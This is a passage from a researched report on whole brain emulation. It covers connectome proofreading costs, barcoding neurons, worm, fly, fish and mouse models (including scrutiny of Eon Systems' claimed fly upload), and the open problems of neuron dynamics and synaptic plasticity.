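The tenfold fall in errors comes from a direct comparison between methods, while the 84-fold gain is an upper figure relative to earlier labour estimates. The data were also high-quality electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues say the result would transform the economics of connectomics if it holds for other datasets and kinds of microscope. Whether it does matters for cost because the cheapest proposed scans use light microscopes on expanded tissue.

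Other groups have made smaller gains with different methods. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used past corrections to train software that suggests new ones. On the male fly data, the software found 90% of the useful joins for 20% of the human effort, and the team accepted about 200,000 joins without checking each by hand. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) uses the shapes of neurons to find errors, but notes that large connectomes still need proofreading after segmentation. Better images also help. For pyramidal axons in a recent mouse hippocampus sample, proofreading took about a fifth of the usual effort, which would reduce the $400 cost to $80.

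### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart before anyone traces them. It uses viruses to deliver genes for proteins that can spread throughout a cell. Each neuron receives a random combination of the genes and fills with the corresponding proteins, which act as a barcode. After the animal's death, researchers expand the tissue and read the barcodes in several rounds of staining. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode and compatible shapes, software can join them without following the fibre through every image in between.

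Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. The scientific paper, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, reports a scan of about 10 million cubic micrometres with 23 channels for barcode proteins and synaptic markers. Combining barcodes with shape made automatic tracing eight times as accurate, and software could reconnect fibres across breaks of hundreds of micrometres. Tolerating such gaps would make lost sections much less damaging.

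The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that received barcodes, and the sample was about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Getting barcodes into nearly every neuron is harder. One of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of cells in the brain, and the barcode proteins also have to spread evenly into the thinnest branches.

Barcodes would not be unique in a human brain. Twenty-five proteins, each present or absent, give about 34 million combinations, so around 2,400 neurons would share each one. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, although their positions would often distinguish them. Neurons also have to make the barcode proteins themselves, so the viruses would have to reach the donor's brain while the donor was alive. The method therefore can't help with a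 brain that has already been preserved.

### Whether $100 million is now enough for a mouse

Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, roughly a hundredth of the cost implied by the Wellcome report. Later in the essay, however, he puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and only subsequent ones in the tens of millions. Even those figures assume that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

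The higher figure looks more realistic for a first attempt. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million, not including the cost of microscopes. Barcodes might reduce that further, but nobody has shown that the savings from all three methods can be combined in one sample. PATHFINDER's published test used electron microscope images of unexpanded tissue, while PRISM uses light microscopes and has so far labelled only some of the neurons.

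A whole mouse connectome is still years away. Schons reports that a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. One-thirtieth would be about 17 cubic millimetres, many times larger than the MICrONS sample. The connectome of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, should come sooner. When Schons wrote, researchers had imaged and segmented one larva and were still proofreading the result, and he expected the finished connectome in 2026.

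### The same calculation for a human brain

Schons writes that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, without saying whether he means an hour of computing or of human work. He almost certainly means human work, because the number is exactly 84 times 800, and 800 cubic micrometres per hour is close to the rate implied by spending 300,000 person-years on a 500 cubic millimetre mouse brain. If the number were the speed of one computer, we could infer little about labour from it, since many computers can work at once.

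At 67,200 cubic micrometres per person-hour, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million person-hours. A human brain, with 2,400 times the volume, would take about 18 billion person-hours.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (mm³) | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Person-hours at 800 µm³ an hour | 625 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Person-hours at 67,200 µm³ an hour | 7.4 million | 18 billion |
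| Cost of those hours at $10 an hour | $74 million | $180 billion |
| Proofreading cost per neuron | About $1 | About $2 |
| Total allowed per neuron by a $1 billion budget | About $10 | About $0.01 |

Ten thousand full-time proofreaders could therefore finish a mouse brain in four or five months, but a human brain would take them almost 900 years. To finish it in five years, each would have to work another 180 times as fast. Even if the eightfold gain in accuracy from barcodes cut the labour remaining after PATHFINDER to an eighth, which is optimistic, a human brain would still take more than 2 billion hours of proofreading.

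Money is a slightly smaller obstacle than labour. Proofreading would cost $180 billion, less than twice the $100 billion threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' summary. Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, including the microscopes, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. But hiring and training enough people would be impractical at any plausible wage, because even a million proofreaders would need nine years. A human connectome therefore depends on software accurate enough that people check only a small sample of its work, whereas a mouse connectome could be finished with a few thousand person-years of correction.

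How accurate the tracing software has to be depends partly on the kind of emulation. Builders of a generic emulation might be able to replace a badly traced neuron's wiring with wiring typical of its cell type. This would work less well for a personal emulation, because the connections that differ from the typical pattern may hold the person's memories. Nobody yet knows how many wrong connections either kind could have and still work.

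## What worm, fly, fish and mouse models have achieved

Small animals provide the best evidence of how near emulation is. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for worms and flies, and they can compare a model's activity and behaviour with the living animal's. Good emulations of these animals don't yet exist, which suggests that making a working brain takes much more than a wiring diagram. However, a few models have predicted more than one might expect from so little data.

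### The worm: forty years with a wiring diagram

The 1986 connectome of *C. elegans* listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It combined data from five worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten more, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40% to 50% of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

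The wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and this gap is unusually large in the worm. Most of the worm's neurons seem to vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes. They also release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on neurons with no synaptic link to the sender. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram.

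The early models therefore relied on a lot of guesswork. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project begun around 2011 to explain how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology. The project's software connects a model of the neurons to a soft simulated body. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let current in and out of a cell), so the team had to infer other values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm could move, but it couldn't react to anything it touched because signals ran only from the neurons to the body. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, used a simpler model of 279 neurons in which forces on the body also changed the neural activity. When they injected simulated currents and pushed on the simulated body, the model produced movements typical of a worm.

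The most detailed attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and set the parameters of the others according to their function. They took the wiring from the connectome, then used an optimisation procedure to adjust the properties of the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the same pattern as in living worms. When they connected the network to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment, the worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical.

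BAAIWorm reproduces a single behaviour and simulates fewer than half of the worm's neurons. It doesn't learn, whereas a real worm can learn to approach a smell it associates with food. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides. BAAIWorm's match with living worms' neural activity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team tuned the model's synapse strengths to produce that match, and many other sets of strengths could produce much the same pattern.

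Better recordings would narrow the choice, but nobody has recorded a worm's whole nervous system at once. Schons puts the record at about half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. The longer report he wrote with Zanichelli and others gives a slightly higher figure, citing a study that followed about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. That study measured activity 1.7 times a second, which is too slow to capture fast signals.

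Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a neural network to continue a recording of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms, and their networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending the forecast ninefold would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the trend in their results continued.

### The fly: feeding and grooming from the wiring

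The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet models of it have made more impressive predictions. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses some of the total, and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold.

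The model has few adjustable parts. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain, with a plus sign if the sending neuron excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. Shiu and colleagues set that constant by trial and error.

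Researchers tested the model by switching on its sugar-sensing neurons and letting the activity spread. It correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, then checked by activating the predicted neurons with light in living flies. When they switched on the model's touch-sensing neurons, the activity reached the small circuit of cells for cleaning the antennae.

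A second model from 2024 covers the fly's visual system. Researchers took the wiring between 64 types of visual neuron from the connectome and trained the unknown parameters on a visual task. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the model could predict the behaviour of individual neurons in a living brain, so researchers can test an idea on a computer before spending months on an experiment. Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a later study of grooming that compared a connectome model's predictions with how real flies coordinate their head, antennae and forelegs.

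These are the strongest results from any of the animals, because the models predicted experimental findings that hadn't been used to tune them. But the behaviours are simple reflexes, with fairly direct routes from sense organ to muscle. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain in Shiu's model was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and that the model doesn't fly, court or learn. Mineault adds that brains differ little from fly to fly and that much of their function comes from the wiring, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A method that works with one tuned constant in a fly may therefore do much worse in a mouse.

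### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Michael Andregg of Eon announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly a copy of a biological brain moving a body.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon combined Shiu's brain model, the 2024 visual model, and an existing simulated fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons (the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body), and moves the body accordingly. For instance, simulated dust activates touch neurons, which activate the descending neurons for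 grooming.

Most of the skill in the movements comes from outside the brain model. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful to control things like turning and forward speed. The company chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. Separate controllers, trained in software to imitate real flies, then computed the leg movements. The visual system was running, but Eon concedes that its activity was "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The model also lacks hunger and learning.

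The 95% accuracy figure that circulated with the video describes Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body. Wissner-Gross's announcement, republished by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* both give it as the accuracy of that model's predictions of motor behaviour. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, citing Eon, instead describes it as how closely the virtual neurons' firing matches that in a real fly's brain. That can't be true of the brain as a whole, because nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult fly. The 95% is most plausibly a score for predictions about a few feeding and grooming circuits, and it doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the virtual fly reproduces. Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but The Verge's reporter,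 who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, couldn't work out what that meant.

Neuroscientists objected mainly that a walking body is poor evidence of a working brain model. Within about two weeks, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington had attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body this way might do the same. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told the magazine that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

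Brunton's experiment shows that a trained controller can make a simulated fly walk even with a worm's connectome in place of the fly's. Peer reviewers of the preprint, *The digital sphinx*, agreed that Eon's claim deserved the challenge, but pointed out that Brunton's group hadn't tried a random network either. One reviewer noted that worm circuits produce rhythms, which could help with walking, and suspected that a worm connectome would have more trouble with a task such as visual navigation.

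Eon's remaining evidence is that the brain model triggered suitable actions in response to taste and dust. Shiu's model had already produced the feeding and grooming responses without a body, so the demonstration doesn't bring emulation much closer. Eon had also released little that outsiders could check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the published code covered the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the new link to the body. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Eon has nevertheless promised a mouse emulation within two years.

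Andregg told Mindplex that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. The male fly connectome, which is newer than the one Eon used, could help because it includes the nerve cord, which carries commands from the brain towards the muscles. Mineault calls this a potential game changer for simulation. The connectome's release also prompted people to post videos of the fly's brain apparently playing video games. Mineault could find the code for some of these, and most of those didn't run a complete loop from sensation to movement. In one video the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said the system was overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others.

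### The fish: activity and wiring from one animal

The larval zebrafish may be the best animal for testing how far wiring can explain activity. Its neurons fire spikes as ours do, and its transparent body lets researchers record most of its brain at work through a microscope, with coverage of about 80% at best, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The recordings are slow, however, and track calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active but often don't distinguish individual spikes.

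Lueckmann and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, turned one such recording into a public test. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva, and entrants must predict what those neurons will do next from their recent activity. The first models did better than naive baselines but left a lot of room for improvement. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) improved the forecasts with a model that works directly from the microscope's video instead of first reducing it to one signal per neuron.

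None of these forecasts used the fish's wiring, so even a model with a perfect score would have been a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. But researchers are also mapping the connectome of the same fish. They can then test whether a model given the wiring predicts activity better than one without it, and differences between individuals won't confound the comparison. If the wiring helped a lot, there would be more reason to think a connectome could substitute for recordings that nobody can make in a larger brain. If it helped only a little, human emulation would need some other kind of data, and probably a lot of it.

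Fish models that use wiring have so far covered only parts of the brain. One model accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Others, placed in simulated bodies, have reproduced the fish's tendency to swim along with moving scenery.

### Mouse and human models: size without measured wiring

The largest models are of mammals, and researchers have learned more from them about computers than about brains. In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to SciTechDaily, the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It simulates electrical signals travelling along the neurons' realistic branches.

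The team took the properties of the cells and the broad pattern of connections from the Allen Institute's databases. Nobody has mapped which neuron connects to which across a whole mouse cortex, so the model's wiring is a plausible reconstruction. The project showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size. The model has no body, so it could not be tested against a mouse's behaviour. It also leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki, who worked on the project, called it a technical feat but "only the first step".

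In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a much larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, which would have taken about ten hours. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI can show only large bundles of fibres, not single neurons or synapses. The model also averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

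This model matched a human brain only in its number of neurons. Because its wiring was invented, it couldn't have contained the author's memories, and there is no reason to expect it to think. It is evidence that the computing hardware is further along than the biological data.

### Why there is still no emulated worm

Sceptics often ask why anyone should expect a human emulation when nobody has emulated a worm. Schons replies that the worm is much harder to record than its size suggests. Having fewer neurons doesn't help much if the microscope can't reliably track them. The worm's head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow.

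Timing and money are the other usual excuses. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, so for about twenty years after the first connectome they lacked the best tool for measuring how each neuron affects the others. OpenWorm depended on a loose community of contributors, and no large institute has made emulating the worm its main job. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the field needed an equivalent of the Allen Institute. In 2023, another group proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments but haven't published a budget.

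The replies explain the delay fairly well, but they also concede the sceptics' best point, that a connectome isn't enough and the missing data are hard to collect. Recording a whole mammalian brain would be harder still. The argument about funding is plausible but untested, since nobody has made a well-funded attempt.

However, the worm may be a misleading guide to other brains. It relies heavily on neuropeptides and smooth voltage changes, and spiking brains may be easier to model from their wiring, as the fly results suggest. The lack of a working worm emulation is therefore strong evidence against expecting a working human emulation soon after a human connectome, but only weak evidence that emulation is impossible.

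### What would count as a real emulation

A convincing emulation of a small animal would include at least 90% of its neurons, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues use for a "whole" brain. Its builders would fix all the parameters before testing, then compare the model with living animals in situations they hadn't used for fitting. The model would have to predict the activity of individual neurons as well as the animal's movements. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, makes the same demand in its criticism of Eon.

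One good test of this kind involves a ring of neurons in the fly's brain that works as a compass. A patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model shows this patch. A faithful model should produce the patch without special training and move it correctly as the simulated fly turns.

The builders should also silence or stimulate chosen neurons in both the model and living animals, then compare the effects. This is a harder test than matching ordinary activity, because a model can reproduce the usual patterns for the wrong reasons and fail when someone changes one of its parts. Shiu and colleagues' model passed a limited version of this test for feeding, so their result is stronger evidence than Eon's video.

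If a trained controller links the brain to the body, the builders should also test the same controller with a shuffled connectome and the same amount of training, and the real wiring has to do clearly better. The model should also produce many behaviours with one set of parameters and switch between them for the same reasons the animal does, such as hunger or a threat.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute cited scientists who estimated that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could be three to eight years away. That seems possible for a model that passes these tests over a few minutes of behaviour. It is more doubtful for a model that also learns from experience as the animal does. Its builders would have to know how each synapse changes over hours and days, and hardly any of the data behind today's models cover that.

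## The rules by which neurons respond and change

Even a flawless connectome is not enough to simulate a brain, because it lists only which neurons connect. A simulation also needs equations for what the neurons do. Some of these equations describe forward dynamics, which is how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. Others are update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks as a brain learns. Neuroscientists have had good equations for forward dynamics for decades and mainly lack the numbers to put into them. For update rules, they lack most of the equations as well.

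### How a neuron responds

The leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model follow one of the simplest equations for a spiking neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + RI

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V<sub>rest</sub> is its resting value, I is the current arriving from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets. A connectome shows which neurons contribute to I, but not the size of each contribution or the values of τ, R and the threshold, so two brains with identical wiring could behave quite differently.

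More realistic models use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track sodium and potassium currents separately. These models also divide each neuron into compartments whose voltages can differ. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, though very detailed models could need hundreds. Each extra compartment or type of current adds more unknown parameters.

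Researchers can estimate these numbers by adjusting a model until it matches recordings, but, as with BAAIWorm, many sets of numbers can fit equally well. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that more data alone doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For a human emulation, the numbers will have to come largely from dead tissue anyway, so it matters a great deal which features of that tissue a scan has to capture.

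### The argument from the speed of thought

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, has an argument that narrows the list. He set it out in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, and it runs as follows:

1. People can perceive something and react to it quickly, so each neuron involved must respond faster still.
2. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to travel far in that time. They can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but not much more.
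3. Any fast signalling outside the synapses must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals depend on differences in voltage, and in brain tissue these exist only across membranes.
5. All the information processing behind thought therefore depends on what happens at membranes and synapses.

The second step is easy to check, because diffusion time grows with the square of distance. A molecule that crosses a 20-nanometre synaptic gap in a microsecond needs about 25 seconds to diffuse 100 micrometres.

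If the argument works, an emulation can ignore most of what a cell contains, including its DNA and internal scaffolding. Dalrymple thinks it doesn't follow, as people often assume, that the shapes and connections of the membranes are all one needs to know. Proteins embedded in the membranes turn chemical signals into electrical ones, start and end spikes, and release neurotransmitters. These proteins differ in how fast they act and which ions they respond to. Dalrymple would bet that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter, so a scan would have to measure the density of each kind throughout every neuron.

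He put the chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle at about 70%. He thought the most likely way for his plan to fail was that microscopists couldn't label enough of them. One possible solution is many more rounds of washing and restaining. He also suggested joining several fluorescent molecules into a multicoloured tag for each protein, but called chemistry his weakness and wasn't sure this would work.

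Labelling 36 proteins would take six to nine passes, which would raise the time for the fast expansion scan from 16,000 microscope-years to between 96,000 and 144,000. Thirty-six labels is also well above the twenty or so that expansion microscopy can probably handle.

### Can shape stand in for chemistry?

Much of this expense would disappear if a cell's chemistry could be inferred from its shape. According to Dalrymple, the connectomics researcher Sebastian Seung has proposed that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that cells of one type behave in roughly the same way at every synapse, and that geometry alone is enough to distinguish the types. Software could then identify each neuron's type from a scan and look up how that type behaves.

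Dalrymple thinks this is unlikely, because much of what a person remembers seems to be stored in the relative densities of receptors at particular synapses. Two neurons of the same type would then differ at the synapses that store memories. He allows that a synapse's size might reveal enough, in which case X-ray scans that show only structure could be sufficient.

Both could be partly right. A neuron's type might determine its threshold and ion channels while its synapses still vary with experience. That would help a generic emulation most, since it needs typical values and doesn't have to recover anyone's memories. Testing the idea still requires measuring the proteins, but only in samples from each brain region. Software could learn from these samples how shape relates to protein density, then estimate protein density from a cheaper scan of the whole brain.

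### Glia and other slow processes

A weakness of the argument from speed is that a slow process can set the values that a fast one uses. Thiergart gave glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as an example. Glia influence how synapses transmit signals and how fast signals travel along a neuron, so a model without them could get even quick responses wrong.

Dalrymple replied that he had seemed to rule out too much. He put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30%, but still found it very plausible that researchers would need to learn something about how glia behave. He added that whatever glia compute probably also depends on their membrane proteins, and that any brain scan would include them anyway. If the two risks were independent, his figures would leave a 21% chance of avoiding both. They probably aren't independent, since a method that could label enough proteins in neurons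 would help with glia too. His percentages are personal judgements, not the results of a calculation.

Thiergart suggested that a model might not need to simulate glia separately if it could represent their effects through neurons' membrane proteins, though she wasn't sure this would take less computation. Sandberg thought glia might carry out a sizeable amount of slow computation, which would take a lot of memory but less processing power. He was worried by how little research there is on glia and suggested characterising them as an early goal.

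Sandberg thought the most plausible obstacle was a more general one, the difficulty of telling why a simulation disagrees with living tissue. The cause might be a software error, a bad scan, a faulty recording or missing biology. Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. Organoids are convenient, but they have no behaviour to compare with the model's, so they can't show whether an emulation would think or remember properly.

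### Predicting function from structure and molecules

The best evidence that structure reveals function comes from a 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues, who recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same connections with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues call the experiment a landmark and write that synapse size reliably predicted synaptic strength. Kording and colleagues are more cautious, writing that size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in some classes of synapse. The result is encouraging, but many kinds of synapse remain untested. Electron micrographs can also reveal which neurotransmitter a fly's synapse uses, and the genes active in a neuron help predict its electrical behaviour.

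Kording and colleagues propose combining such clues in an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler". This machine learning model would use images of brain tissue with its molecules labelled to estimate the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength and speed of each synapse. It would give a range for each number, since similar-looking synapses can behave differently. To train it, researchers would stimulate neurons, measure their responses, and then image the same tissue. They would need to do this for hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several conditions. The trained model could then be used on brains that nobody had recorded from.

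The training data don't exist yet. The MICrONS mouse sample pairs structure with activity, but it lacks molecular labels and most of the detailed electrical measurements. Kording and colleagues think the necessary experiments are demanding but feasible with methods now in development. They suggest testing the idea first on the retina, where scientists can control the light input, record the output spikes, and recognise most of the cell types. They write that if the idea fails there, the whole programme fails. A test on the worm could show whether adding molecular labels improves on predictions from the connectome alone.

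*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that tested how much can be learned from wiring without molecular data. Dvali and colleagues found that the worm's signalling network differs in architecture from its connectome. Currier and Clandinin reported that rare strong connections constrain predictions of what a neuron does, which suggests that a few large synapses deserve more attention than their numbers imply. Neither result rules out the compiler, since the proposal assumes that wiring alone is insufficient.

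*Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to infer the function of each cell type in the fly brain. The prompt combines published descriptions of other cell types with the strength of the pathways linking them to the one in question. It omits anything already known about that cell type, to avoid biasing the answer. The inferred functions could help scientists decide which experiments to run, but they don't specify a neuron's threshold or time constant.

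The compiler is still a proposal, and some of its likely problems have no obvious solution. Small chemical changes to a protein can alter how it works, and some may disappear after death or go undetected by the available antibodies. Counting receptors doesn't show how many are working. Small errors in billions of estimates might average out, as they often do when engineers run an artificial neural network at lower precision, or they might accumulate. Kording and colleagues expect that builders would at least have to adjust the finished model using larger-scale measurements such as average activity. Arkhipov and Philip Shiu worked on both the compiler proposal and the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the enthusiasm for this approach comes partly from the same people.

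### How synapses change

Models already reproduce the briefest changes in synapses fairly well. A synapse that fires repeatedly may weaken for a few seconds as it runs short of neurotransmitter, and a standard model treats the neurotransmitter as a supply that runs down with use and recovers over time. Learning depends on changes that last much longer. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks.

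The best-known rule for lasting change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires just afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. A common version makes the change in strength proportional to e<sup>−|Δt|/τ</sup>, where Δt is the time between the two spikes and τ is a constant, so spikes closer together have more effect. This rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, and more elaborate versions also account for further spikes or the calcium entering the cell. These rules describe changes under particular laboratory conditions, and nobody knows how well they apply to the irregular activity of a living brain.

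Estimates of whether emulation is feasible usually leave these changes out. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate computing needs for a simple model and a moderately complex one. Neither includes long-term plasticity, and they acknowledge that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. The omission is understandable, because it is hard to estimate the computing needs of a process when nobody knows its equations. Schons counts neuroplasticity among the components of an emulation and notes that no existing model has all of them.

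Better scans alone won't fill this gap. Scanning destroys the tissue, so it captures each synapse only once, and a second brain scanned a week later would contain different synapses. Some microscopes can follow synapses in a living animal, but only near the surface of the brain and without showing most of the molecular changes inside them. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they don't receive the inputs they would get in a brain.

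Some learning also happens outside the synapses. One commenter on Dalrymple's discussion gave the example of the worm's preferred temperature, which experience can reset through signalling inside a neuron. The change takes several hours and requires the cell to make new proteins. A model restricted to fast electrical activity would leave this out.

### How accurate the update rules must be

The effects of drugs, genes and brain damage give some idea of how much error an emulation could tolerate. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. Researchers have linked a difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in cognitive style. But some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue. This might suggest that the update rules have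 to be more accurate than the forward dynamics.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Benzodiazepines also change how neurons respond from moment to moment, so their effects can't be attributed to the update rules alone. And an injury removes some neurons and leaves the others working normally, whereas a wrong equation would affect every neuron of a given type. The drugs do show that a small chemical change across the whole brain can alter a person's memory or mood while leaving them coherent. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone on long-term medication. That could be a serious failure for an emulation of a particular person, but a generic emulation might still be useful.

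Errors in update rules could also build up. If a synapse's strength grew by an extra 1% each day and nothing corrected it, after a year the synapse would be about 38 times its correct strength. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses within limits, and an emulation would need accurate versions of those too. A model that behaves normally for an hour could still fail after a month, and the surest way to test for this is to run it that long.

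### What it would cost to measure the rules

The most direct approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a chosen way, wait for a set time, and then fix them and measure how their molecules have changed. Fixing kills the cell, so each measurement gives a single point in time. Growing the neurons costs roughly $10 to $30 per well, and reading out the result takes 15 to 60 minutes on a microscope. Each measurement would therefore cost about $30 to $100 before buying the equipment. A campaign lasting about a year might cost the following, where a culture system is an automated incubator that holds about 38,000 wells:

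| Measurements | Microscopes | Culture systems | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

These figures are rough and assume the microscopes run almost continuously. The number of measurements needed is much more uncertain than the price of each one. Researchers worked out the classic spike-timing curve for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, while detailed models of a single signalling pathway have taken 1,000 to 10,000. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If each of 1,000 types needed 1,000 measurements, a million would be enough. But if the rules depended on which type connects to which, there would be up to a million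 pairings, and even 100 measurements for each would bring the total to 100 million. Measuring the rules could then cost more than the fast expansion scan.

Even with unlimited money, researchers would have to wait for cells to grow. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, so two rounds of experiments, one to find the rules and another to check them, would include two to six months of growing time. These neurons would have developed without a body, sleep or ordinary experience, so researchers would still have to test the rules in an animal.

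Computer simulation could avoid the wait, but at present it costs far more. Simulating ten seconds of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse) takes about 2,400 processor-core hours. A run covering minutes or hours, with more of the relevant chemistry, might cost $20,000 to $2 million even on efficient graphics chips. Because a simulation records every molecule throughout the run, researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments, but that doesn't make up the difference in price.

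People probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which their neurons respond and change, so one large set of measurements of these rules could serve many emulations. Emulating a particular person might require further tests to account for that person's genes.

### What an emulation could do without learning

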